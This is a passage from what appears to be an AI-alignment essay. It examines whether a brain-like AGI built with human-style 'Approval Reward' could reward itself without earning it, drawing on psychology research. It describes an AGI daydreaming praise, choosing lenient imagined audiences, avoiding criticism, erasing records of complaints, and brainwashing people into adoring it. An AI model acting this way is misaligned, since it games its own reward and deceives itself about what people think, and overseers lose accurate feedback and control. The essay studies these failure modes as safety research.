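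Older work by Oettingen suggests that the kind of positive thinking matters. According to *When Aspirations Exceed Expectations*, she and a colleague found that students who fantasized more about doing well in an exam did worse, while students who *expected* to do well did better. An expectation is usually based on past experience, which a fantasy doesn't require. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* suggests that a fantasy lets people enjoy success now, so further effort seems unnecessary. To counter this, it recommends imagining the success and then the obstacles to it.

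This seems to conflict with Byrnes's example of the person saving for a car, who keeps going for three months because he enjoys imagined approval. The explanation may be that the saver feels proud of saving, so he has to keep saving to deserve it, whereas the students imagined they had already won the prize, which left them nothing to do. If so, an AGI that imagined approval for what it was doing now would be much less worrying than one that imagined approval for a finished job. Neither Byrnes nor Kappes and Oettingen tested the two kinds of imagined approval against each other.

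### Does the pleasure wear off?

*Thought for food* (Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau, 2010) describes five experiments in which people who repeatedly imagined eating a food, such as cheese, then ate less of it than people who imagined eating it fewer times, imagined eating a different food, or did not imagine eating at all. Scientific American reported that people who imagined eating 30 M&M's, one at a time, later ate half as many as people who imagined putting 30 quarters into a laundry machine. The researchers concluded that imagining eating the food made people want it less but not like it less.

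Camerer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the imagined eating result in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. They tried to reproduce 21 findings and succeeded with 13, and the new effects were on average about half the size of the originals. The imagined eating replication had a p-value of 0.0006, according to the *Thought for Food* page in FORRT's online record of replications.

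If imagined praise affects an agent the way imagined cheese affected people, the agent might get tired of fantasizing and go back to work, which would be good. But people in the food experiments lost some of their appetite for real food. An agent that had imagined enough praise might likewise lose interest in what real people thought of it.

The comparison also raises a problem for Byrnes's guess. If imagined approval stopped being rewarding as quickly as imagined food does, the last few thousand glances of the day would bring almost no reward. Either the appetite for approval recovers much faster, or people glance at their imagined audience less often than he thinks.

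Brain scans offer some further evidence that imagined pleasure fades with repetition. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015) found that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging how good things are, was less active for pleasant future events that people had imagined often than for ones they had imagined rarely. The pleasure may have faded, or a familiar scene may take the brain less work.

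### People who can't stop daydreaming

For some people the pleasure doesn't fade enough. *Maladaptive daydreaming* is a proposed psychiatric disorder in which people spend hours in vivid, emotional fantasies and find it hard to stop, and their work or relationships suffer. The fantasies often have plots that continue for years.

Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz (2022), in *Maladaptive Daydreaming*, gave a questionnaire to 1,023 people in Israel to estimate how common maladaptive daydreaming is. In the sample that represented the general Jewish population, 16 of 383 people (4.2%) scored above the cutoff for a suspected disorder. Among those aged 18 to 30, 8.5% did. The researchers could not interview the general-population sample, but they invited the 24 high scorers in two student samples to interviews. Fifteen agreed, and nine of them (60%) met the proposed criteria. Taking 60% of 4.2% gives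 an estimate of 2.5% for the general population.

This is a rough figure, since it applies the results of 15 student interviews to a different group. Questionnaires alone give much higher numbers. In *Childhood traumatization and dissociative experiences among maladaptive and normal daydreamers*, a Hungarian study, 12% of 474 students and 20% of 243 people from Facebook groups scored above the cutoff. The participants volunteered, and only 2.2% of the university's students took part, which probably raised the numbers.

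The Israeli interviews show that vivid fantasy can be harmless. Three of the people who were not diagnosed had rich, absorbing daydreams that caused them no trouble. Those who were diagnosed described something closer to an addiction. One had thought the daydreaming took only a few minutes, then timed it and found it could last an hour and a half. Another said of the fantasy world, "There it's fun and I feel good".

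We can't tell from this how much of the pleasure comes from imagined approval. Many interviewees talked about escape, and a story can be absorbing for other reasons. But the disorder is evidence that a reward people produce entirely by thinking can hold their attention for hours, even when they want to stop.

*Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale*, a December 2025 paper, describes how the habit can grow. Daydreaming at first brings pleasure and relief from feelings such as loneliness, shame or boredom, but it may then take up more and more time and replace healthier ways of coping. Lonely or ashamed people probably also get little real approval. If that contributes to their daydreaming, an AGI might be most likely to turn to fantasy when the people around it seldom praised it or often criticized it.

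### What holds people back, and whether it would hold back an AGI

Most people don't have this problem. Several things seem to protect them, and an AGI would not automatically have them all.

Imagining is only weakly rewarding, partly because most people's imagination is weak. Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz think that most people cannot daydream vividly enough to become addicted. Dabas and colleagues estimated vividness from brain activity and found that, in the mostly pleasant condition, people reacted more strongly to the scenes they imagined more vividly. An AGI with a copy of the human circuit would have this protection by default, but only to the extent that its imagination was poorer than its senses. The gap might be small if people praised the AGI mainly by typing to it, because it could compose an equally convincing message itself, without having to imagine a face or eye contact. Programmers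 who wanted a larger gap would have to build it in.

The appeal of imagined approval would fade partly by default. A brain-like AGI would learn continually, as *Social drives 1* says the brain does, so it would soon drop a daydream that brought no reward, but not one that reliably brought a little. When people tire of a treat, the reward itself shrinks with repetition. Except in special cases such as curiosity rewards, AI reward functions don't work this way, and the same input produces the same reward however often it is repeated. Programmers would have to add this effect and limit it to imagined praise so that the AGI didn't tire of real praise.

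People also have other needs that can interrupt a daydream, such as hunger or a wish for real company. An AGI would have no such needs by default, since its only innate drives would be the ones in its reward function. Adding Sympathy Reward might not draw it away from fantasy, because an agent can imagine happy friends as easily as admiring ones. A drive that depended on something outside the agent's head, such as its battery charge, would be harder to satisfy by daydreaming. But, as described earlier, rewards for outward results teach an agent to avoid getting caught.

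Worry interrupts pleasant thoughts as well. In discussing sympathy, Byrnes asks why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend when looking away would be more comfortable. Part of his answer is that anxiety draws attention to unpleasant facts whether we like it or not. It probably does the same to someone daydreaming about applause the night before a deadline. To be interrupted this way, an AGI would need a built-in rule that made urgent problems take over its attention. The circuit for Approval Reward doesn't include one, because the circuit's attention reflex responds only to people.

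Byrnes also answers that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Approval Reward could restrain daydreaming in the same way, since most people would be embarrassed if their friends knew how much time they spent on it. An AGI with Approval Reward would have this protection without an extra mechanism. But the protection is not always enough, as one of the Israeli interviewees said, "I wouldn't want people to know this about me", and kept daydreaming. It also fails if the agent imagines an audience that doesn't mind daydreaming.

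## Choosing a more lenient imagined audience

Someone who has let down a strict friend can feel better by thinking about an easygoing one instead. They can still believe that the strict friend disapproves, as long as they stop thinking about her. An AGI with Approval Reward could do the same. Its reward at any moment would depend on whom it was thinking about, so it could collect more approval than it deserved even if its beliefs about everyone it knew were accurate.

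### Whose opinion counts

Byrnes says that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, who seem awesome to them, and ignore or deliberately break the norms of 40-year-olds. A 13-year-old may know exactly what his father's friends think of his clothes and not care.

In the circuit Byrnes proposes, someone's opinion counts only if you are thinking of them as a person. It then counts for more if you see them as a friend and if dealing with them feels important. Admiration matters mostly because it goes along with this feeling of importance. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* says that admiring someone gives them the power to crush your self-esteem, so meeting them feels like a big event. Byrnes thinks people also react automatically to height, because a tall person could beat them up, and learn who can affect their lives, both of which add to the feeling.

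Attention is the easiest of these to steer, since an agent can switch from one person to another in a fraction of a second. It can also use attention to change the friend-or-enemy setting. In an example from Byrnes, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Carol sees Ella lying, she expects that her anger at the lie would impress Doris, so she may direct her attention in a way that makes her angry. Importance is harder to change at will. People who seem important also draw more attention, so the critics whose opinions hurt most are the hardest to stop thinking about.

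People's choice of friends affects whose reactions they imagine. Byrnes expects that someone whose friends look down on his interests will stop mentioning those interests, and may drift away and find friends who think they are cool. From then on, the new friends come to mind instead.

### How disapproval stops hurting

Byrnes lists five ways disapproval can fail to register with an agent. One, misreading the critic's reaction as positive, requires a false belief. The other four don't change what the agent believes about the critic's opinion.

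All four can become habits in the same way. Suppose thinking about an angry boss brings a reward of −4 and thinking about lunch brings 0. Switching from the boss to lunch leaves the agent 4 better off, and learning strengthens whatever thought came just before the improvement. The agent doesn't need to intend to avoid anything. Byrnes describes this process in *Social drives 1* for people who can't bear to see a friend suffer, and says it works for disapproval too.

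The simplest habit is not to think about the critic. In a discussion of sympathy, Byrnes made a comparison that suggests when people will do this. He might pick up a single piece of litter in a corner of the park, but if somebody has spread a dumpster's worth of trash there, he will go to another part of the park. Similarly, mild disapproval might lead an agent to fix what it did wrong, while overwhelming disapproval might lead it to stop thinking about the critic. Programmers who made disapproval hurt more, hoping for a better-behaved AGI, could end up with one that avoided thinking about its critics.

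An agent can also pay attention to someone without reacting to them as a person. Byrnes's examples are looking at a person's deformities instead of their face, and thinking of them as an automaton. The same can happen with someone's disapproval. An office manager might read forty angry complaints as a satisfaction score of 62% and feel nothing. This could be a particular problem for an AGI that received most of its criticism as text. Unless something in the text made it think of the writer, it could understand every word of a complaint and lose no reward.

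Seeing the critic as an enemy goes further, because it makes their displeasure pleasant. Byrnes thinks we come to see people as enemies when they make our lives worse, as when two sisters want different dinners and their parents can order only one. Since criticism is unpleasant, a frequent critic might come to seem like an enemy too. Programmers could prevent this by keeping the setting from going below zero, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls easy and obvious. Byrnes's reservation is that an AGI with no capacity for spite might have trouble recognizing it in others, because the circuit uses the agent's own feelings to read other people's.

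The last habit is to treat the critic as unimportant, which weakens the disapproval without reversing it. A powerful AGI might do this even without a motive to escape criticism. If a person's importance depends partly on how much they can affect your life, people would seem less important to the AGI as it needed them less, and their approval would bring less reward. A copy of the human circuit might therefore work worst in the most capable systems, unless programmers set the importance of people by some other rule.

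### Experiments on private audiences

Baldwin and Holmes (1987), in *Salient private audiences and awareness of the self*, tested whether people judge things differently depending on whom they have in mind. They asked 40 female students to picture the faces of either two campus acquaintances or two older family members. Later the women read a sexually permissive story and rated how enjoyable it was. They tended to give ratings that the people they had pictured would have accepted, so those who had pictured campus acquaintances rated the story higher. The effect was strongest in women who sat near a small mirror, which psychologists use to make people more self-aware.

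In a second experiment, 60 male students failed at a task after thinking about either someone whose acceptance depended on success or someone who accepted them regardless. Men who were made self-aware judged themselves much as the person they had thought about would have. This resembles the worry about an AGI, because the same failure hurt less when the imagined audience was more forgiving.

Both experiments in *Priming relationship schemas* (Baldwin, Carrell and Lopez, 1990) flashed pictures too briefly for people to recognize. In one, psychology graduate students evaluated their own research ideas after a flash of either a senior member of their department scowling or another colleague looking friendly. The students thought less of their ideas after the scowl, but either the person or the expression could have caused the effect. In the other experiment, only the person differed. Catholic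 women read a sexually permissive passage and then saw a flash of a disapproving face, either Pope John Paul II's or a stranger's. They rated themselves lower after seeing the Pope, as one would expect if disapproval hurts more when it comes from someone important.

These results deserve limited trust. In the first experiment, dividing 40 women by audience and by mirror leaves about ten in each group, and results from groups that small are often flukes. Priming, the use of a brief or unnoticed cue to influence later behavior, has also done badly in replications. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, and only about a quarter of the social psychology findings held up. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover and colleagues (2017) combined many experiments in which people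 saw pictures of watching eyes, a cue similar to the Pope's face, and found no overall effect on generosity.

The flashed faces are the weaker evidence because they depend on people reacting to something they didn't notice. Baldwin and Holmes asked people to picture someone deliberately, which is more like ordinary thinking. Thinking of your grandmother probably does affect how you feel about a racy story, though the size of the effect is unknown.

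Even if all the results are real, they don't show that people pick lenient audiences, because the researchers chose the audience every time. A better test would have people do something that their parents would dislike and their friends wouldn't mind, and then measure whom they thought about.

### Cartoon characters and the dead

An imagined approver can be someone the agent could never meet. Byrnes considers this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist fears that a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist points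 out that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have their hero compliment them, which the optimist dismisses as very uncommon.

The optimist is right that this kind of motive is safer for everyone else. A man who wants to be worthy of a fictional detective has no reason to seize power over real people to win the detective's approval. But he can also get that approval by simply imagining a detective who likes him. With a real friend, he would have to impress or deceive her, and she might not cooperate.

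The pessimist is right that people do this. In 1973 Paula Smith published *A Trekkie's Tale*, a parody of *Star Trek* fan fiction about Lieutenant Mary Sue, the youngest officer in the fleet, whom the whole crew adores. Fans still call this kind of character a Mary Sue, usually as an insult. So the habit was common enough to parody, and other fans could tell when the heroes praised a character too easily.

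This mockery helps keep a fictional approver strict. Published stories record what the detective likes and despises, and other readers will object if someone gets him wrong. One commenter on Byrnes's work suspected that fictional approval and group approval have similar constraints. That seems right for shared stories, but someone who keeps a story private doesn't have to face other readers, and neither would an AGI that never wrote its daydreams down.

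Byrnes himself gives a reason to reject the optimist's answer that the behavior is uncommon. Under *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a commenter objected that the people he knew of in philosophy and long-term strategy mostly wanted the approval of real people, not of fictional or historical characters. Byrnes replied that he wasn't very interested in what people mainly do, because if a few people sometimes do something, a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how. By the same standard, a few fan fiction writers are enough to show that a brain can invent its own flattery. Their rarity is also weak evidence about an AGI, which might write in seconds a story that takes a person all evening.

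Imagined audiences can also be stricter than real ones. Byrnes believes some people act on their self-image even when they are confident the people they care about most will despise them for it. He also thinks people who see themselves as rebels are almost always following somebody's norms, perhaps those of a film character or a historical figure. A woman who reports her employer's fraud while her colleagues shun her may be thinking of her dead father, who would have been proud. She has changed her audience just as the fan fiction writer has, and most people would admire her for it. A designer who prevented an AGI from changing its audience would also prevent changes like hers.

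### Whether easy approval is worth less

Even if people could think about anyone they liked, and learning favored whatever felt best, they might still keep a strict father in mind, partly because his approval means more to them. Most people would rather have one kind word from a demanding teacher than ten from a stranger. If the people who are easiest to please are usually the ones who matter least, an agent gives up some reward whenever it switches to a more lenient audience.

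A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an agent knows a strict boss and an easygoing neighbor. Let *w* be how much each person's opinion counts, and let *a* be how they would feel about the agent's work, with 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The reward for thinking about someone is then *w* × *a*. The boss has *w* = 4 and approves only of careful work. The neighbor has *w* = 1 and approves of anything. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

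| The agent's imagined audience | Careful work | Sloppy work | Gain from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the boss | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Whichever of the two feels better | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| An invented approver who counts as much as the boss and likes everything | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that can choose its audience thinks of the boss when it has worked carefully and of the neighbor when it hasn't. It still has a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one, mostly because it avoids the sting of the boss's disapproval. It could avoid nearly all of that sting by thinking about nobody, so the low value of the neighbor's opinion does little to keep it thinking about the boss.

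Byrnes's account of powerful people suggests that easy approval can be attractive even when it comes from people who don't matter much. He thinks powerful people surround themselves with flunkies because it feels nice. A flunky's praise may count for little, but it comes all day, and flunkies never disapprove. He also thinks that powerful people's employees become flunkies because everyone cares especially about approval from important people. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent, but when talking to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong pull to please and impress them.

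The last row of the table is the most worrying because the reason to be careful is gone. It requires someone who matters a great deal and is very easy to please, and many children have a grandmother like this. People may also come to admire those who already share their tastes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines Bob, who loves wine. Bob gets excited when he meets people who talk about wine, the excitement turns into admiration, and he becomes proud of being the sort of person they would approve of. He now admires people who approve of something he was going to do anyway, even though he didn't look for an easy audience.

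Inventing such a person may be harder. An invented approver can't hire, leave or hit the agent, so the agent has less reason to feel that anything is at stake. People may also get used to praise. Byrnes once suggested, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, that someone used to being admired might enjoy it only when they are admired more than usual. He has since disowned most of that post, but if this part is right, an approver who liked everything would soon become boring.

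Other parts of Byrnes's theory suggest that the invention could work. Knowing that a character is made up doesn't seem to prevent the feeling. As a child, Byrnes mildly liked Superman, in his sense of liking someone whose opinion you might care about, though he would have found it ridiculous to say he admired him. An agent could also make its invented approver feel important by copying a real person, for example by giving it the director's voice and her way of pausing before she speaks. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the predictor that reacts to how people look learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. If a similar rule holds for voices and manner, imagining the approver would never teach the agent that it was harmless, so it would keep feeling important.

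Practice might make the invented approver more rewarding as well. If people become friends in our minds by being associated with good things, each pleasant imagined compliment should make its source seem friendlier, which should make the next compliment more pleasant. In the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, people came to like acquaintances after imagining nice scenes with them, which is some evidence for the first half of this loop.

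Most people don't seem to rely on praise from admirers they invent, so something probably limits this in humans, though nobody has measured what. An AGI might not have the same limit. Unless its designers fixed whose approval could count, it could imagine thousands of characters, and ordinary reward learning would lead it back to the ones whose approval was most rewarding.

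## Shifting beliefs about what other people think

Even if designers fixed whose approval could count, an agent could still be wrong about what those people thought. Suppose an AGI writes reports for Rosa, an engineer whose opinion matters to it. If it believes she liked the last report, it gets Approval Reward, even if she threw the report away. Byrnes lists this among the ways disapproval can fail to hurt. In *Social drives 1* he describes the same problem in sympathy, where people who can't bear to see a friend suffer sometimes invent reasons to think the friend is fine.

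A false belief could do more harm than a daydream. Someone who imagines praise usually knows it is imaginary and gets only faint pleasure from it, but someone who wrongly believes that a person praised them may feel as good as if it were true, and will also act on the belief. For example, an AGI that wrongly thought Rosa liked careless reports would keep writing them.

### Learning from what happens

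Byrnes thinks the brain defends itself well, though not perfectly, against wishful thinking. In *Valence & Beliefs* he points out that people don't spend all day opening their wallets, expecting each time to find them full of cash. He attributes this to the brain training its world model separately from its motivations. The world model constantly predicts what the person will see, hear and feel next, and when a prediction fails, the model changes to fit what happened. AI researchers call this self-supervised learning. Seeing that a wallet is empty corrects the belief that it is full, however much its owner wanted the money.

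In the learning rule for daydreams, V ← V + η(r − V), the agent's estimate moves towards the reward r. A simple rule for beliefs looks similar but has no reward in it. Let p be the AGI's estimate of the chance that Rosa will like a report, and let o be 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. After each report:

p ← p + η(o − p)

Say that the AGI starts at p = 0.9, that η is 0.3, and that Rosa dislikes three reports in a row. The estimate falls to 0.63, then 0.44, then 0.31. The AGI loses a pleasant belief, and nothing in the rule allows it to hold on to the higher number. (A real world model would be far more complicated, but the same point applies.)

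Byrnes has compared wanting a more pleasant belief to wanting to teleport. Teleporting might bring a large reward, but he can't do it. Similarly, if he knows that Sally is unhappy, he basically can't think that she is happy, at least not directly.

This protection works only if Rosa shows what she thinks and the AGI notices.

### How reward still affects beliefs

Reward doesn't train the world model, but it trains the agent's actions, including what it reads, whom it talks to and what it pays attention to. Those choices determine what evidence the world model learns from, and Byrnes calls this a loophole. His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model will then learn from the stories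 in the usual way, and he will end up with a sincere belief.

An AGI could reach a false belief about approval by the same route. Suppose 100 people comment on its reports, 60 favorably and 40 unfavorably. The AGI reads all the favorable comments but only 10 of the unfavorable ones, because criticism is unpleasant to read. Of the 70 comments it has read, 60 are favorable, so it concludes that 86% of its readers approve. It learned correctly from each comment it read, so to find the mistake it would have to think about which comments it skipped and why, which is also unpleasant.

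*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses the term *motivated reasoning* for people's tendency to arrive at the conclusions they want. Part of it is deciding when to stop thinking. Byrnes says that working out how to open a coconut feels good because you keep the open coconut in mind the whole time. Working out how your own design might fail means keeping the failure in mind, so people avoid starting or quit as soon as they find an excuse. This is why organizations often give this work to a separate "red team", whose members want the design to fail. Suppose Rosa replies to a report with "Interesting approach." The AGI would find it pleasant to think of reasons why she meant this as praise and unpleasant to think of reasons why she didn't, so it would probably conclude that it was praise.

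People also avoid checking whether their fears are true. The blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* describes people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and dread opening their budgeting program, so their finances get worse. The post speculates that reward might train some beliefs slightly. It couldn't train them completely, because then people could teach themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. But if such a belief were "5% reinforceable", they might learn not to check.

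Byrnes's explanation only requires reward to train actions, such as opening the budgeting program, not beliefs. If the post were right, programmers could solve the problem by keeping reward entirely out of the world model's training. But if Byrnes is right, an AGI trained that way would still learn not to ask Rosa what she thought.

Avoiding evidence can require knowing fairly accurately where it is. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, one person describes trying not to see some brownies on a kitchen counter. They compromised by glancing at the edge of the counter and avoiding the part where the brownies were most likely to be. An AGI that understood Rosa well might also know which questions not to ask her, so a better world model wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem.

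Liking something can also affect beliefs about it more directly. Byrnes thinks the brain treats how good something feels as one more piece of information about it. For example, someone who likes Amazon will probably think it less likely that the company is breaking antitrust law. This isn't always a mistake, since good qualities often go together. But an AGI that felt good about a report might take the feeling as a sign that Rosa liked it too.

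People can hold false beliefs about others' approval without any motive to do so. Byrnes thinks we assume by default that other people feel as we would, until we notice that the assumption leads to wrong predictions. In his example, an eight-year-old boy begs him to watch a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care whether the boy can beat the boss, watches anyway, and says again that he doesn't care, but the boy still beams and thanks him. Most adults would have been more polite, which would have made it even harder for the boy to learn the truth.

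People do learn to be realistic about many things. Hardly anyone fools themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because if they are wrong they get wet. Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning is much more common in politics, where a wrong belief does not directly harm the person who holds it. Being wrong about other people's opinions sometimes does direct harm and sometimes doesn't. A man who wrongly thinks his boss adores him may find out when he asks for a raise, but if he is wrong about his neighbor he may never find out.

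Byrnes also recommends making it feel good to look for your own mistakes, for example by spending time with people who admire the habit. An AGI with Approval Reward might therefore be proud of facing criticism, as long as the people it admired cared about accuracy.

### When a pleasant mistake is worth having

Economists have studied how optimistic a person would be if they held whatever beliefs made them happiest overall. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy expecting good things as well as getting them. They define well-being as:

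W = E[ (1/T) Σₜ Ê(U | sₜ) ]

Here T is the number of periods in the person's life, U is the utility of everything they get over that life, and sₜ is what has happened by period t. Ê is an average that uses the person's own beliefs about how likely things are, and E is an average that uses the true probabilities. In the simplest case, someone looks forward to an outcome in one period and gets it in the next. Leaving out the discount for waiting, this becomes:

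W = ½ Ê(u) + ½ E(u)

The first half is the pleasure of looking forward, which rises with optimism. The second half is the average outcome, which optimism makes worse because the person acts on false beliefs. If only the final outcome counted, accurate beliefs would be best. That would be true for an agent rewarded only for Rosa's real reactions, but with Approval Reward, the agent is also rewarded for thinking that she will be pleased.

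Brunnermeier and Parker show that a little optimism usually brings a first-order gain and only a second-order cost, meaning that the gain grows in proportion to the size of the mistake while the cost grows with its square. The cost starts so low because someone with accurate beliefs is already making the best choice, and a slightly different choice is nearly as good.

Suppose Rosa has a 50% chance of liking the AGI's next report. For each percentage point by which the AGI overestimates this chance, it gets 0.02 more reward while it waits for her reply. It also spends six minutes too little on checking the report, because it thinks she is easier to please than she is. The loss from poor checking is 0.1 times the square of the hours missed. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

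| Overestimate | Extra reward while waiting | Checking time missed | Loss from poor checking | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 | 6 minutes | 0.001 | +0.019 |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 1 hour | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20 points | 0.40 | 2 hours | 0.40 | 0 |
| 30 points | 0.60 | 3 hours | 0.90 | −0.30 |

The net effect is 2d − 10d², where d is the overestimate written as a fraction. This is highest at d = 0.1, so the AGI would get the most reward by believing that Rosa had a 60% chance of liking the report.

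The best overestimate depends on how much harm mistakes do and how long the AGI waits to find out. If poor checking did ten times as much harm, the best overestimate would be only 1 point. If Rosa took twice as long to reply, the best overestimate would be 20 points, because the AGI would enjoy its belief for twice as long. If nothing the AGI did depended on the belief, optimism would do no harm, and the AGI would do best to be certain that she'd like the report. Even then, Brunnermeier and Parker don't allow people to believe things they know to be impossible. A person can believe that their lottery ticket will win, but not that they will win without a ticket. Similarly, the AGI couldn't believe that Rosa liked a report it never sent.

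Feedback can also make pessimism the better choice. The formula leaves out the disappointment people feel when an outcome is worse than they expected. Suppose that when Rosa replies, the AGI also loses 0.03 to disappointment for each point it overestimated its chances, or gains 0.03 from pleasant surprise for each point it underestimated them. Then even a small overestimate would lose more than it gains, and the AGI would do best to underestimate its chances by 5 points.

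Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people were more optimistic when their predictions didn't affect what they earned. Weather forecasters and bookmakers, by contrast, make very accurate predictions. The model also explains why people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average but let them dream of winning a lot. An AGI with Approval Reward might likewise prefer a project with a tiny chance of amazing its director to a dull one that would probably please her.

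The model assumes that a subconscious process picks the beliefs that maximize well-being. On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI would have no such process, only habits of attention that push its beliefs in a pleasant direction. So the model is better at predicting where false approval is most likely than how large the errors would be. False approval is most likely when the belief is very pleasant, mistakes have minor consequences, and replies are slow.

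### Experiments on praise and criticism

If people's beliefs drift towards approval, praise should change those beliefs more than criticism does. In *Positively Biased Processing of Self-Relevant Social Feedback*, Korn, Prehn and colleagues (2012) told participants how peers they had just met had rated their characters. Participants changed their ratings of themselves more when the feedback was flattering. A later paper by Korn and others, *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, found no effect of culture on this bias, although psychologists have long debated whether East Asians flatter themselves less than Westerners do.

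A 2025 experiment with about 60 people, *Effects of depressive symptoms on neuronal processing of social evaluative feedback*, also found a larger response to good news than to bad. Compared with feedback that matched participants' views of themselves, feedback that was better than those views raised their self-ratings by 2.04 standard deviations, and feedback that was worse lowered them by 0.74. Worse feedback lowered self-ratings more when it came from an expert, so participants didn't simply dismiss criticism.

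Good and bad feedback can also change what people think of the test. In *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory*, 25 participants rated the credibility of emotional expressions before and after trying to recognize the emotions. For 24 of them, credibility ratings changed more favorably after they learned their answer was right than after they learned it was wrong. Without feedback, 19 showed the same difference between right and wrong answers, but it was much weaker.

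None of these experiments shows that people are wrong about what others think of them. Korn and colleagues told participants exactly what their peers thought, and the bias appeared in what participants then concluded about themselves. An AGI with the same bias would still know that Rosa disapproved, so it would still lose Approval Reward. The bias might also be partly reasonable. If your friends have called you honest for years, you have good reason to doubt a low rating from someone you have just met. Korn and colleagues also found that people responded more to desirable feedback about *other* people, so self-flattery can't fully explain the bias.

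The 2012 team also scanned participants' brains and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, predicted how biased each person was. Scicurious, in *Compliments only, please*, warned that this part of the study had many confounds, because the same regions might respond to judging others or to processing the feedback.

Another 2025 experiment, *How positive and negative feedback following real interactions changes subsequent sender ratings*, is closer to the question because it measured what feedback people expected from peers they had met. Their expectations changed after both praise and criticism, which suggests that beliefs about approval respond to bad news. They also quickly changed their opinions of the peers who gave the feedback. So an agent might learn correctly that someone disapproves and then lower its opinion of them, which could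 make the disapproval hurt less.

### People who underestimate approval

People often make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much others like them. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018) had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes. On average, the 34 people in the analysis rated how much they liked their partner at 5.82 out of 7, but guessed that their partner would rate them at 5.17. Since everyone was also someone's partner, the two averages would have been the same if the guesses had been accurate.

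Two trained assistants then watched videos of 15 of the conversations. Their estimates predicted how much participants liked each other, but did not reliably predict how much participants thought their partners liked them. Boothby and colleagues concluded that people show they like each other and their partners overlook the signs. This is plausible but uncertain, because with so few people, the assistants' estimates could have been related to what participants thought nearly as strongly as to how much they were liked.

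More contact didn't quickly fix the mistake. In a third experiment, 102 people talked for as long as they liked, from 2 to 45 minutes, and the gap was about the same however long they talked. At workshops on talking to strangers, 100 people guessed how interesting their partner would find them, and the guesses were too low by 0.37 on a five-point scale. After about five minutes of talking, the difference was 0.68. Among college students who lived together, the gap lasted for several months. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Sprecher (2025) found the gap again in a combined sample of studies of people getting acquainted.

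Boothby and colleagues think politeness hides people's true feelings, and that after a conversation people dwell on their mistakes and assume their partner noticed them too. One of those colleagues, Margaret Clark, suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *You Probably Made a Better First Impression Than You Think* that people are "self-protectively pessimistic" until they find out whether someone likes them. That fits the example in which disappointment made pessimism the better choice.

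Modesty might explain some of the gap, since people may not want to say that a stranger liked them. Boothby and colleagues argue against this because the gap was 1.14 points among the shyest third of participants and only 0.25 among the least shy. But shy people may also give more modest answers. And participants didn't think their partners disliked them, since 5.17 is well above the middle of the scale.

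These people probably got less Approval Reward than they had earned. An AGI might not make the same mistake, because with only the circuit Byrnes proposes, it could have the human motive for optimism without the worry and self-criticism that work against it.

### Why an AGI might be easier to fool

Byrnes expects any highly capable AGI to have some motivated reasoning. If it can use its intelligence and motivation to decide what to learn and think about, its desires will influence its evidence and so its beliefs. If it can't, he doubts it could do original science as well as people do. On this view, programmers could remove the problem only by making the AGI much less useful.

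He doesn't think this will matter too much, because a smart enough AGI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and would learn habits to correct itself. He also suggests, only partly as a joke, giving it a copy of *Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are. In a comment on *Valence & Beliefs*, he adds that programmers should adjust its motivations so that it is excited to read the book.

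This answer is more convincing for beliefs the AGI needs for planning. It would need to know whether Rosa would send a report back, and it would soon find out if it was wrong. It would have less need to know why. It could correctly predict that she would ask for changes but wrongly believe that she asked because she admired its work and wanted it to be perfect. It might therefore predict people's behavior very well and still be wrong about their feelings, which Approval Reward depends on.

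An AGI would also get much less feedback on each thing it did. If it wrote 1,000 reports a day and Rosa read five, her reactions couldn't directly correct its beliefs about the other 995. Her replies would probably be short and polite, without a frown or a tired voice to show what she left out. Asking her more often would help, but she couldn't read everything.

Some beliefs about approval are impossible to check. An AGI might believe that Rosa would approve of its plan if she knew everything it knew, or that people born a century from now will be grateful. People hold beliefs like these too, but an AGI might make many more of its decisions in situations that nobody else understood. The less its overseers understood, the more it would have to rely on guesses about what they would think.

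The ability to change its own world model would weaken the protection further. A person can't choose to forget a frown, but an AGI might be able to erase its records of Rosa's complaints or choose what its world model trained on. A planning agent might not do this on purpose, but something similar could happen by accident. Suppose the AGI wrote imaginary conversations in which Rosa praised it, and programmers later trained it on its old files without separating her real messages from the invented ones. Its world model would then learn to predict the praise, just as it would if she had written it.

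## Whether a planning agent would choose to generate its own approval

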